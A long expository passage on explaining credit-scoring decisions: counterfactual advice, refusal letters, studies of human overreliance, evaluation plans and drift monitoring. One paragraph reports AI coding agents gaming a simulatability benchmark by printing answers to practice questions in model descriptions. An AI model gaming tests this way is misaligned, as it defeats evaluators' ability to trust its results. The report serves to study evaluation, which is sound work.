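Our applicant's contributions add up to −1.2, which is a risk of 23%, and the lender refuses anyone above 9.1%. The table shows what happens if some facts change and the rest stay the same. The contribution of debts falls from +0.9 to +0.1 if debts are 30% of income, and to −0.4 if they are 10%. Missing no payments contributes −0.5, and having no savings contributes +0.2.

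| Change | Total | Risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 23% | Refuse |
| Debts cut to 30% of income | −2.0 | 11.9% | Refuse |
| Debts cut to 10% of income | −2.5 | 7.6% | Approve |
| Debts cut to 10%, using up her savings | −2.1 | 10.9% | Refuse |
| A year without missed payments | −2.4 | 8.3% | Approve |
| Debts cut to 30% and a year without missed payments | −3.2 | 3.9% | Approve |
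| The same, using up her savings | −2.8 | 5.7% | Approve |

The applicant's debts make the largest contribution, but cutting them by a third isn't enough to change the decision, while a year without missed payments is. A contribution shows how far an input moves her from the average applicant, not how much she could gain by changing that input.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure the possible gain directly. For each input they list every value the person could reach and calculate

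responsiveness = (reachable values that lead to approval) / (all reachable values).

If our applicant can lower her debts to anything from 0% to 45% of income, and the lender would approve her below 15%, debts score about one third. The only possible change to her missed payments is a drop to zero, which leads to approval, so they score 1. Her job and savings score 0, because neither could lower her total by the 1.1 she needs.

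The researchers applied this to credit records from FICO. Of the people a logistic regression model refused, 41.0% could have gained approval by changing one input, 36.8% needed to change at least two together, and 22.2% had no route to approval. The researchers then listed the four inputs with the largest SHAP values for each person, as many lenders do. For 77.3% of people, changing any single input on the list would have left them refused. No method could have brought this figure below 59%, the share of people for whom no single change was enough, but the SHAP lists missed nearly half of those whom one change could have helped. Leaving out inputs that nobody can change reduced the figure only to 70.3%.

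### Two letters to the applicant

A lender that reports only the largest contribution might send the letter in the first column.

| | Misleading notice | Accurate notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | We refused your application because your debts are high for your income. | We refused your application because you missed one payment in the past 12 months (in March) and your debts are 45% of your income. Your savings and six years in your job counted in your favour, but not by enough. |
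| What would have changed the result | Reducing your debts will improve your chances. | We would have approved you if you had missed no payments in the past 12 months, or if your debts had been below 15% of your income and you still had savings. Cutting your debts to 30% would not have been enough by itself. |
| Limits | | This applies only to your application. We will use the same rules if you apply again within 12 months. |
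| If you disagree | | Tell us if any of these facts is wrong, or if something unusual caused the missed payment. An officer who did not handle your application will review it. |

Every sentence in the misleading notice is true, but an applicant who followed it could spend months cutting her debts to 30% and be refused again. She also couldn't tell the lender that its record of a missed payment was wrong, because she wouldn't know that the missed payment had affected the decision.

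The accurate notice is longer, and some readers will skip parts of it. It gives two ways to gain approval, following Wachter and colleagues, who argue that several different counterfactuals may help more than the one closest to the applicant's present situation. Which one is closest also depends on how the lender measures distance. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, one lender treats an extra $5,000 of income as equal to another year in a job, while another uses $10,000. The two lenders could give the same person different advice, and neither scale measures how hard the change would be for her.

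### Versions for the officer and the auditor

The officer has three minutes to decide whether to refer the case, and the auditor has to reproduce the decision, so they need to see different parts of the same calculation.

| | Loan officer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Risk 23%, threshold 9.1%: refuse. Retrained versions of the model give 17% to 30%, all above the threshold. | Total −1.2, risk 23.1%, threshold 9.1%; model version and date |
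| Reasons | One missed payment and debts at 45% of income. Without the missed payment, the risk would be 8.3%. | Baseline −2.2; debts +0.9; missed payment +0.7; job −0.4; savings −0.2; the source of each fact |
| Next step | The record does not show why she missed the payment. Ask her, and refer the case if the cause was temporary and has ended. | Recalculate the result and each change mentioned in the letter; check the method for choosing reasons; read the officer's note |

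The officer's version points her to the one fact that could justify overruling the model. It leaves out the log-odds, which she could look up. The lender should generate all three versions from one stored calculation so they can't contradict each other.

### Advice that people can't follow

People can rarely change one input without affecting others. In the table of changes, our applicant would gain approval by cutting her debts to 10% of income, but not if she used up her savings to do it, which is why the letter mentions savings. Barocas and colleagues describe a similar problem with income and years in a job. An applicant who learns only that he should earn more may move to a better-paid job, which resets his years of service and can leave him below the threshold. If he waits for a raise instead, his income and years of service both increase, so he needs a smaller raise than the lender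 told him.

Some advice makes no sense. Cheon and colleagues trained boosted trees on another credit dataset and found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who, if only his or her income changed, would have to earn at least 581 less to be approved. Another applicant used 99% of his available credit. The model would have approved him at 66% but not at 55%, so lowering his credit use further could turn an approval into a rejection. Monotonic constraints on income and debts prevent both problems, which gives the lender another reason to use them.

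When no change an applicant could make would lead to approval, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and alerting the developers or regulators. The alert is sensible, but withholding the explanation would be a mistake. An applicant can still use it to check the facts about her and challenge how the lender used them, and the law generally entitles her to reasons anyway. The lender can give the main reasons and add that it knows of no change that would currently lead to approval.

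The lender also chooses which outcome to give advice about. Suppose it offers loans at 6% and 15% interest. Telling an applicant how to qualify for the 15% loan would be accurate, but she may not realise that a different change would qualify her for the cheaper one. Barocas and colleagues warn that a lender could pick whichever outcome earns it more. They suggest considering a legal duty to advise in the applicant's interest, like the duty lawyers owe their clients.

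### When the model changes before she reapplies

Our applicant may have to wait months before the missed payment drops off her record. If the lender retrains its model in the meantime, having no missed payments might contribute −0.35 instead of −0.5. Her risk would then be 9.5% instead of 8.3%, and the lender would refuse her again even though she had done what it asked.

The advice itself can cause the model to change. If many applicants avoid missed payments by borrowing from relatives, a clean record will become weaker evidence that someone can repay, and the retrained model will reflect this. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) therefore proposes a standard for such advice. If following it would get someone accepted by the original model, the updated model must accept them too, however many such people appear in the new training data. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable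 Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) considers lenders and others who can accept only a limited number of people, where the cut-off can also move. If rejected candidates all raise their scores to the old cut-off and reapply, the increased competition can push the new one above their scores.

The lender could ask for more than the minimum. If our applicant both cut her debts to 30% and missed no payments for a year, her risk would be 3.9%, which leaves room for the model to change. But she would have to pay off a third of her debts to protect herself against the lender's own decisions. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) argues that developers should bear more of this burden. When several updated models are about equally good, developers can choose one that keeps past advice valid. The lender would therefore check recent refusal letters against each candidate before replacing the current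 model.

According to Barocas and colleagues, Wachter and colleagues would go further and have the law treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. In the accurate notice, the lender makes a limited promise by fixing the rules for 12 months. That promise could be expensive if a recession made the rules too generous, so the lender might prefer a shorter period. If the lender makes no promise, the letter should warn the applicant that the rules may change.

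### Causes and general rules

Wachter and colleagues point out that one can state a counterfactual without knowing what causes what. The lender's letters should keep to counterfactuals about its decision. The lender knows, for example, whether more years in a job would have changed that decision, but not whether they would have made the applicant better able to repay.

Readers can also turn an explanation of one case into a general rule. Our applicant might tell a friend that the lender accepts debts at 45% of income from anyone who pays on time. Suppose the friend has the same debts and has missed no payments, but has been in her job for a year (+0.3) and has no savings (+0.2). Her total is −1.3, a risk of 21%, so the lender refuses her. Google warns against generalising from single cases. An officer who sees 20 refusals a week is especially likely to infer rules from them, so the lender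 should also show her the model's curves.

### Text written by a language model

A language model could turn the contributions into friendly prose, but it could also change their meaning. It might leave out the missed payment, write "rising debts" when the record shows only the current level of debt, or add a plausible reason that the credit model never used. Readers may not notice, because detail tends to make an explanation more convincing. In one study that Miller describes, participants considering why Fred went to a restaurant rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry", although two facts can't be more likely together than either is alone.

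A well-written explanation isn't necessarily useful. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) had two language models write explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, based on SHAP values. The same models then judged how large the error in each forecast was. They were right 39.2% of the time with the text and 41.7% with the same figures but no text, a difference that could easily be chance. The text didn't improve accuracy on any of the paper's five tasks, and it seemed to make the models less likely to flag forecasts based on abnormal inputs. No people took part, so the study doesn't prove that such text would mislead readers, but it does give a reason to test the text on them.

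Zytek's Explingo system uses a language model to write explanations and then grades them for accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness. A lender that tried this should reject any explanation that fails on accuracy, even if it scores well on the rest. But with only six inputs, the lender doesn't need a language model. It can write a few fixed sentences, have officers and lawyers approve them, and use software to fill in the facts.

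### When to withhold an explanation

Google advises developers to consider whether an explanation might confuse people, help someone abuse the system or reveal confidential information. For a lender, the severity of each risk depends on what the lender discloses.

**Gaming.** Barocas and colleagues see gaming as changing an input without doing what the lender had in mind. An applicant who moves a loan into her husband's name, for example, changes her record without paying off the debt. They cite other work on gaming but don't measure how common it is. The lender can reduce the risk by verifying income and debts, while still explaining its decisions to honest applicants. Secrecy is easier to defend for fraud checks, because a fraudster who learned that ten applications were blocked for coming from the same phone would use ten phones next time.

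**Copying the model.** One refusal letter reveals little about the model, but a public tool for trying other inputs could reveal all of it. Suppose each of the lender's six inputs has 20 possible values, there are no pair terms and the tool displays exact risks. An outsider could enter one case, then change one input at a time, and recover every contribution in 1 + 6 × 19 = 115 tries. Barocas and colleagues warn that offering many counterfactuals carries the same risk, and cite a 2016 paper on stealing models by querying them. The paper is evidence that copying is possible, but not that competitors often do it to lenders. The lender can give the tool only to officers, or let applicants try a few changes and see the decision without the exact risk.

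Showing an applicant a similar borrower's record could identify that borrower, particularly in a small town. The lender can give a summary instead, such as nine defaults among 40 similar borrowers. According to Google, a model's predictions can also reveal details of its training data, so removing names from the records doesn't fully protect borrowers' privacy.

### Audit, appeal and human review

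When developers can't or shouldn't explain a decision, Google suggests audits, appeals or a way to give feedback. It offers no evidence on how well these work. An auditor can check whether the lender treats groups of applicants fairly, but a woman whose own record is wrong would need to appeal, and to do that she has to know what to contest. Even if the lender won't describe its fraud check, it could at least tell someone who has been blocked which documents would prove their identity.

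Human review works only if the reviewer has the time, information and authority to reach a different answer. Doctors reviewed the choices made by the health-cost algorithm described earlier, yet the share of Black patients in the programme hardly changed. If the lender's reviewers overturn two of 400 refusals, the model may be very good or the reviewers may be approving whatever it recommends. The auditor can find out by secretly adding 20 refusals with known errors to the real appeals and counting how many the reviewers catch.

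## Testing whether explanations help people

The lender's explanations match its model, but they may not help its officers make better decisions. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* that researchers largely relied on "you'll know it when you see it" to judge interpretability. They proposed three levels of testing, which differ in who takes part and how closely the task resembles real work.

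### Three levels of evidence

| Level | Example for the lender | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Real users doing the real task, or part of it ("application-grounded") | Officers decide which past applications to refer to a senior colleague | The explanations help these officers with this task |
| People doing a simpler task ("human-grounded") | Members of the public guess what the model will do with an applicant | People can follow this kind of explanation in similar conditions |
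| A measure without people ("functionally grounded") | Developers count the inputs and pair terms | The model does better on that measure |

A measure that doesn't involve people supports a claim about human understanding only if earlier work has shown that the measure tracks understanding. Doshi-Velez and Kim therefore recommend such measures mainly for kinds of model that have already been tested with people. They also accept these measures when a method is still immature or when an experiment on people would be unethical. A measure that hasn't been checked against human understanding can mislead. For example, the sparseness scores described earlier were usually better for damaged explanations than for intact ones.

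Simpler tasks cost little to run, and large numbers of lay people can do them. They also let researchers isolate one factor, such as time pressure. But someone who can predict what a model will do may still be poor at spotting its mistakes, so success on a simple task doesn't show that decisions will improve.

For real tasks, Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing a system's explanations with those that people write for each other, which is a demanding standard. If a senior loan officer's note helps a junior colleague more than the lender's list of reasons does, the list could be improved, even if it is more helpful than no explanation.

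### Measuring understanding and decisions

To measure simulatability, the lender can show officers an applicant's record with the explanation and ask what the model will decide. It can also show them a refusal and ask what change would have led to approval. Doshi-Velez and Kim call these tasks forward simulation and counterfactual simulation. The lender should use equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that nobody can score well by always guessing "approve". If officers guess the model's predicted risk instead of its decision, the lender measures the average gap between their guesses and the predictions.

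To test whether officers can detect the model's errors, the lender needs cases that it knows the model got wrong. The lender should count false alarms as well as the errors officers catch, because an officer who questions every recommendation will catch every error.

Decision quality is how good the final decisions are, preferably measured by their cost to the lender. Overreliance is the share of the model's wrong recommendations that people follow, and underreliance is the share of its correct recommendations that they reject.

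Asking people how much they trust the model is no substitute for these measures. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) compared two groups who received advice from the same AI. One group followed significantly more of the AI's wrong advice, yet the median trust score was 3.38 in both groups.

### How 86% accuracy can hide 60% overreliance

Suppose officers make 100 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right on 85 of them (all the figures in this example are invented).

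| | Officers follow the model | Officers reject its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 80 | 5 |
| Model wrong | 9 | 6 |

Because there are only two possible answers, officers who reject a wrong recommendation give the right answer. They are therefore right 80 + 6 = 86 times, one more than the model alone. But they accept 9 of the 15 wrong recommendations, an overreliance of 60%, and reject 5 of the 85 correct ones, an underreliance of about 6%. Officers who accepted every recommendation without reading it would still be right 85% of the time, with an overreliance of 100%.

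The lender can't tell from the 60% how often the model changed an officer's mind, because that depends on what the officers would have decided without the model.

| Officers' own answer | Model's answer | Cases | Right after seeing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 9 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 0 |

The officers would have scored 74% without the model. In six of the nine cases where they followed a wrong answer from the model, they had already made the same mistake, so the model misled them in only three. If most of the overreliance comes from shared mistakes, the officers probably need better information about applicants. The lender should change how it presents the model's advice if that advice is leading officers to abandon correct answers.

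*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes two measures that use only the cases where a person's first answer differs from the AI's. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, here 15 of 20 cases, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is how often people who were right keep their answer when the AI is wrong, here 6 of 9 cases, or 67%.

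Accuracy also doesn't measure how much the errors cost the lender. Suppose the model's 15 errors are three missed defaults at 5,000 each and 12 wrong refusals at 500 each, a total of 21,000. The officers correct six of the wrong refusals but none of the missed defaults. In the five cases where they reject a right answer, they approve two people who default and refuse three who would have repaid. This leaves five missed defaults and nine wrong refusals, which cost 29,500. The officers make 14 errors, one fewer than the model, but their errors cost the lender 8,500 more.

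### Visible weights and unusual apartments

Some of the best evidence on transparency comes from four experiments with 3,800 participants, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with help from a model that predicted each price as a weighted sum of facts about the apartment. Everyone saw the same eight facts and the same predicted price. The researchers varied only whether the model used two of those facts or all eight, and whether participants could see its weights.

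The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group without a model. The others practised on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then moved on to 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's prices for them were much too high.

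Participants who could see the weights of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. This supports Google's claim that people form a clearer picture of a system when they understand its parts, at least when it has few parts. But these participants did not follow the model significantly more closely than those who had the eight-input black box. Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model's predictions were more accurate than their own. On the two unusual apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistakes.

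Scaling the prices down to typical American levels barely changed the results. The researchers suspected that people who were busy with the weights had overlooked the odd layouts, and two further experiments support this. In one, participants estimated each price before they saw the model. Those who could see the weights then corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants received a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

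Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also reanalyzed their first two experiments and found that people who saw all eight weights were the least able to predict the model's output, strayed furthest from its predictions and made the least accurate estimates. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main results.

The lender's model has six inputs, and a full list of their contributions could distract officers from an odd record in the same way. The lender's software could check each record for unusual combinations, such as a high income with no employer, and show a warning before the reasons. The lender should also test the warning, because the officers' task differs from pricing apartments.

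### Seeing the model or being able to change it

People often reject a model's predictions even when they are better than their own, which researchers call algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an additive model like the lender's would reduce this aversion. In the preregistered study, 280 people each made 20 predictions of how many bicycles customers would rent in a given hour, for a bonus of up to £5. The model used six inputs, such as temperature and time of day, and was off by about 80 bicycles on average.

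About half of the participants saw the model's curves. The researchers also varied how much control people had over its predictions. Some could change them freely. The others had to decide at the start whether to use the model. Those who chose it were allowed either no changes or adjustments of up to 50 bicycles per prediction.

People were more likely to choose to use the model if they could adjust the predictions by up to 50 (73.9%) than if they could make no changes (51.1%). Seeing the curves made little difference. The model was chosen by 63.9% of the people who saw them and 60.2% of those who didn't, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

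| Permitted changes | Average error with curves | Average error without curves |
|---|---|---|
| None | 121.6 | 137.0 |
| Up to 50 bicycles | 105.8 | 113.4 |
| Any | 96.6 | 102.7 |

People who saw the curves made smaller errors at every level of control, but the overall difference, 108.8 against 115.9, could be due to chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting such a small effect, so the study can't rule out a modest benefit. Participants also saw the curves only once, before making any predictions, and nobody checked whether they had studied them. The lender's officers will see reasons for each case, which may be more useful.

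Greater control made people more willing to use the model, but they generally didn't improve on its predictions. Even people who could change the predictions freely had an average error of about 100 bicycles. Only 68 of the 280 participants beat the model, and 67 of those 68 had access to its predictions. If the lender lets officers overrule its model, they may accept it more readily, but the lender would still need to check whether overruling it leads to better decisions.

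### Persuasion, effort and stakes

A list of reasons can make a recommendation more convincing whether it is right or wrong. Lukassen and colleagues report that in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021), explanations led people to accept more of an AI's wrong recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of the person and the AI. The problem may extend beyond explanations. Johnson cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, that suggests people working with an AI often do worse than people or the AI alone.

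One possible remedy is cognitive forcing, or designing the screen so that people have to think before they accept advice. The lender could hide the predicted risk until an officer has entered her own view. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) reported in *To Trust or to Think* that such designs can reduce overreliance. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing and second opinions among the measures that improved people's reliance on AI, and list explanations based on inputs or similar examples, and displays of the AI's uncertainty, as having no effect. Only one to three studies support each entry, so the list can suggest what to test but doesn't rank the measures.

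Making people care more about the result doesn't necessarily make them more careful in a useful way. Johnson asked 52 people to diagnose a made-up bone disease from artificial X-rays of imaginary creatures. They judged 40 images alone, then judged the same images in a different order with an AI's recommendations, of which 12 were wrong. For 24 participants, the disease was mild and the bonus was £1.50. For the other 28, it was life-threatening and they could lose a bonus of £4.50. (Everyone received £4.50 in the end.)

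The high-stakes group took longer over each image with the AI but was no more accurate, and it followed more of the AI's wrong recommendations. In the low-stakes group, people whose first answer was right were more likely to stick to it against wrong advice if they took longer. The paper's estimates suggest that extra time neither helped nor harmed the high-stakes group, because the two effects of time almost exactly cancel out. This is milder than the paper's own description, which is that the high-stakes group deferred more to wrong advice the longer they took.

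The study was small and its participants saw recommendations without reasons, so it can't show how explanations would have changed the result. Losing a few pounds is also very different from harming a patient. Still, the lender shouldn't assume that reminding officers how much a default costs and giving them more time will help them catch more errors.

### From lay people to loan officers

Most of these participants were members of the public working online, which is typical. Raees and Papangelis searched for studies that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found 22 that met their criteria. Twenty of these used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. About 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. The average study had about 309 participants.

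Lay people may rely on an AI more than officers would. Raees and Papangelis report that people without expertise in a task tend to rely too much on the AI, especially when the task is complex. An officer who has seen thousands of applications should be better at noticing an impossible income. But if she works with the model for years and finds it right nearly every time, she may become less watchful than someone in a 20-minute experiment. Few studies follow people long enough to test this.

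Explanations don't always help experts, either. Most of the data scientists in the experiment described earlier missed faults in their charts. Lukassen and colleagues also cite an application-grounded evaluation by Jesus, Belém and colleagues (2021), which found that people were less accurate with LIME or SHAP explanations than with the raw data alone.

Doshi-Velez and Kim propose that tasks in different fields may need similar explanations if people have similar amounts of time and experience and ask the same kind of question, about one case or about the whole model. If so, a study of nurses making quick decisions at the bedside might be more relevant to the lender's officers than a study of financial analysts with a week to examine a model. Testing this hypothesis would take many experiments with real users.

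The experiments with lay people are therefore good evidence that transparency can fail to help, and a useful guide to testing for this. The lender can't predict from them how many errors its officers will miss. They are more directly relevant to refusal letters, because most applicants are lay people too.

### Language models as test readers

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. When Lukassen and colleagues had language models judge electricity forecasts, they included a placebo, an explanation written for a different week.

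| Explanation | Correct judgements of the forecast's error | Average confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Written for this forecast | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Written for another week | 45.8% | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of text seemed to raise confidence, though the evidence for the placebo was borderline. Explanations also led the models to flag fewer of the forecasts based on abnormal inputs (15%, down from 30%), perhaps because the text made the abnormal figures sound sensible.

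Placebo explanations would be just as useful in experiments with people. If officers are equally satisfied with reasons taken from another applicant's file, they probably aren't reading the reasons.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, use a language model to measure simulatability. The language model reads a printed description of a trained model and answers questions about it, such as what it would predict for certain inputs or which input would produce a given output. On the 157 questions reserved for final scoring, the language model answered 69% correctly for an ordinary weighted sum and 49% for an EBM.

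The researchers also had AI coding agents invent new models that would predict well and pass more of these tests. Many of the new models did both, but some printed answers to the 43 practice questions in their descriptions, a form of cheating that the reserved questions exposed. A less obvious weakness is that one successful design prints a simplified equation but uses a more precise calculation for its predictions, so its description is closer to a post-hoc explanation than to the model itself.

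Scores from different language models agreed fairly well (correlations of 0.83 and 0.85), but that doesn't show that people would agree with them. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their tests measure what people understand. The EBM may have scored low because its printed description contains long tables of numbers, whereas the lender's officers would see short lists and charts.

The lender can still use a language model to check a draft letter before showing it to anyone. If the model can't work out from the letter which change would have led to approval, the letter has probably left something out. Even when the model finds that change in the letter, an anxious applicant may miss it. Such tests belong with the measures that don't involve people, and they can't replace the readers in the lender's requirement.

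### A study plan for the lender

The requirement page includes a test of whether officers can name the facts behind a refusal. This study tests whether the explanations help them find recommendations they should question. All its figures are invented.

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Participants | 24 officers who took no part in the design |
| Cases | 40 past applications, with the full file for each |
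| Conditions | Each officer sees 20 cases with only the predicted risk and threshold, and 20 with the explanation as well. Half of the officers start with explanations, and each case appears equally often in both conditions |
| Planted errors | Eight of the 40 recommendations, four in each condition, with none in the first three cases of either |
| Officer's task | Accept the recommendation or refer it to a senior colleague, within three minutes |
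| Also record | Time taken, confidence and the reason for each referral |
| Pass mark | With explanations, officers refer at least 64 of the 96 planted errors and no more than 38 of the 384 sound recommendations, and they catch at least as many errors as without explanations |

An officer must be able to discover a planted error from the file. A clerk might have typed three missed payments instead of one, or entered a monthly income as a yearly one. The file might also contain a letter about a hospital stay or a lost job. A later default doesn't by itself make a recommendation wrong, so two senior officers and the auditor should agree in advance which recommendations are sound.

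The lender can find out what officers would decide alone by giving them the same cases two weeks earlier, in a different order and without the model. It shouldn't ask for their answer right before showing the recommendation, unless they will do this in their daily work. The apartment experiments suggest that answering first can itself help people notice mistakes, which would make the explanations look better than they are. Two extra cases with another applicant's reasons would show whether officers are reading the explanations.

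With 96 planted errors in each condition, the margin of error on the difference in detection rates is about 14 percentage points. It could be wider if some officers are much more careful than others. The study could therefore detect a large benefit or harm, but it would probably miss a small one. The lender could narrow the margin by repeating the study with new cases.

The test contains far more errors than officers will normally see, so the lender also has to work out what the pass mark would mean in practice. If five in every 100 real recommendations are wrong, officers who only just pass would refer about 13 cases per 100, and only about three of those would be justified. Senior colleagues need enough time to review all the referrals.

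If the officers fail the test, the lender can shorten the list of reasons, put warnings about unusual records first, or ask officers for their own view before showing the model's. It should then test the new version on fresh cases, because officers may remember the errors the lender planted in the old ones.

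## Testing and monitoring the system

The lender has now checked its model, its letters and its officers' use of both, but those results apply only to the version it tested. A new data supplier, a changed line of code or a retrained model could invalidate any of them. The lender should therefore turn its design decisions into tests that run automatically whenever the data, the code or the model changes.

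### Tests of single parts

A unit test checks one component in isolation. The lender needs at least these four:

| Design decision | Test | Fault it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| The contributions account for the whole score | Add them up for 1,000 records and compare the totals with the scores | The officer's screen leaves out a pair term |
| More missed payments never lower the risk | Check every step of the curve and of any pair table that includes missed payments | Someone retrained the model without the monotonic constraint |
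| The letter describes the decision the applicant received | Compare the model version stored with the decision and the version behind the letter | A new model explains an old model's refusal |
| Whatever raises the risk counts against the applicant | Run the explanation code on a toy model whose risk is known to rise with debts, and check the sign | The letter lists heavy debts in the applicant's favour |

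Selbæk and Hammer ran into reversed signs when they compared explanation methods. For models with numerical outputs, the standard LIME software stores two sets of weights with opposite signs, and reading the obvious set reversed every explanation. They caught this during development and wrote a test that fits LIME to a model whose output is known to rise with one input, then checks that the weight is positive. They also found that SHAP's software for trees explained probabilities instead of the log-odds they had expected, so the contributions no longer added up on the log-odds scale. An automatic check now covers this too.

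Their paper also had a version problem. After they reran the experiments, the tables had the new results but several sentences still had the old ones. Their software now inserts every number in the text, as the lender's software does in its letters.

### Reference cases

The lender should also keep a set of perhaps 60 applications, each with the decision and main reasons that officers expect. Our applicant could be one of them, with an expected refusal because of one missed payment and debts at 45% of income. Others should cover awkward records, such as a missing income figure, a guarantor or a risk just below the threshold. Google recommends a "gold standard" set of this kind, and a separate set of difficult cases in which an error would be especially harmful.

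People should write the expected answers rather than copy them from the previous model. In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues at Google warn against "golden tests", which partly train a model and compare it with a stored earlier one. These tests often fail for harmless reasons and reveal little about the cause, so developers get used to replacing the stored answers without investigating. If officers wrote down why they expected a refusal, everyone can discuss those reasons when the model's answer differs.

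Developers who see the same 60 cases before every release will start adjusting the model to pass them. The lender can replace a quarter of the cases each year and let the auditor keep 20 that developers never see.

### Testing the whole route

An integration test follows an application from the application form to the decision letter, and can catch faults between components that each work correctly. Suppose the training code counts missed payments over the last 12 months, but the live system counts them since 1 January. If an applicant missed a payment in November, the live system would not count it in January. Engineers call this mismatch training–serving skew. To detect it, the lender can save a sample of live inputs, recalculate them with the training code and check that the values are identical.

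Breck and colleagues listed 28 tests and monitoring practices and interviewed 36 teams at Google about them. No test was in place at more than 80% of the teams. The check for skew was among the rarest, although skew had caused problems for many teams. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand lines of code that created its inputs were untested. The paper supports its scoring scale with impressions of Google's systems, not counts of failures, so it is better evidence of what engineers overlook than of how much the tests help.

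Some faults should prevent the system from making a prediction. Google gives the example of an important input that is unexpectedly missing. If the credit agency's connection failed and the lender's software treated the missing data as "no missed payments", our applicant's predicted risk would fall from 23% to 8.3% and she would get the loan. The system should send her application to an officer instead. It should also withhold a prediction when a value is impossible, such as a negative debt. The lender needs to count how often the system withholds predictions, because a sudden increase usually means something has broken.

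Even a thoroughly tested model can fail in live use, so Breck and colleagues recommend using a new model for only a small share of cases at first and practising the switch back to the old one. For a few weeks, two applicants on the same day may be assessed by different models, which is another reason to record the model version with every decision.

### When decisions shape the data

The lender will eventually retrain its model on loans that the model helped to approve. Those records won't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, and officers' exceptions can distort the retrained model just as the loans with guarantors could. Suppose officers approve 50 people with two or more missed payments, each after a temporary illness, and four default (all the lender's figures here are invented). Their default rate is 8%, below the threshold of 9.1%, whereas the rate for people with two or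 more missed payments in the original training records was 26%. A model retrained on these records could start approving everyone with two missed payments, including people who were never ill. A monotonic constraint wouldn't reliably prevent this, because officers' exceptions could make people with one missed payment look safer too.

The lender can record the reason for each exception and either leave those loans out of training or, as with guarantors, add the reason as an input. To learn about the people it refuses, it would have to lend to a few of them, chosen at random. Approving an applicant with a 12% risk of default costs an expected 600 in defaults, while refusing one costs an expected 440 in lost profit, so making 100 such loans would cost about 16,000 more than refusing them. The observed default rate would usually be within about six percentage points of the true one, so the lender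 could detect only a large change. It should limit these loans to applicants whose risk is just above the threshold, since a loan that someone can't repay also harms the borrower.

Applicants also respond to the model. In *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, a data scientist at a major bank describes customers who realised that using their accounts more would raise their credit limits. The bank then added other inputs to limit this effect. Refused applicants may also follow the lender's advice and reapply. As *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* points out, the training data then mix people who changed their records in response to a decision with people who didn't. If the lender marks reapplications, it can check whether the two groups repay equally well.

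### Measuring drift

Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in their relation to the outcome. Banks usually look for changes in an input with the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides the input into groups, and for each group j compares the earlier share of applicants, q_j, with the current share, P_j:

PSI = Σ (P_j − q_j) × ln(P_j / q_j).

Suppose the share of applicants with debts above 40% of income rises from 20% to 35%.

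| Debts | Earlier share | Current share | Difference | ln(current / earlier) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 40% of income | 0.20 | 0.35 | +0.15 | 0.560 | 0.084 |
| 40% or less | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.208 | 0.031 |
| PSI | | | | | 0.115 |

The earlier shares should come from everyone who applied, not just from the accepted applicants in the training records.

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The lender's 0.115 would be a small change. These cut-offs are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, sets the upper one at 0.2 instead. Yurdakul and Naranjo, in *Statistical properties of the population stability index*, object that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they give false alarms or miss real changes.

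Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, builds on their work and sets out a better rule. With n earlier applicants, m current ones and r groups, the lender calculates

nm / (n + m) × PSI

and compares it with a limit from the chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. If nothing has changed, the result exceeds the limit about 5% of the time. With 8,000 earlier applicants, the same PSI of 0.115 can mean different things:

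| Groups | Current applicants | Result | Limit | Could easily be chance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 3.4 | 3.8 | Yes |
| 2 | 500 | 54 | 3.8 | No |
| 10 | 100 | 11.4 | 16.9 | Yes |

A lender that checks six inputs every month runs 72 tests a year and can expect three or four false alarms at this limit. Ba describes a standard correction for testing many inputs at once.

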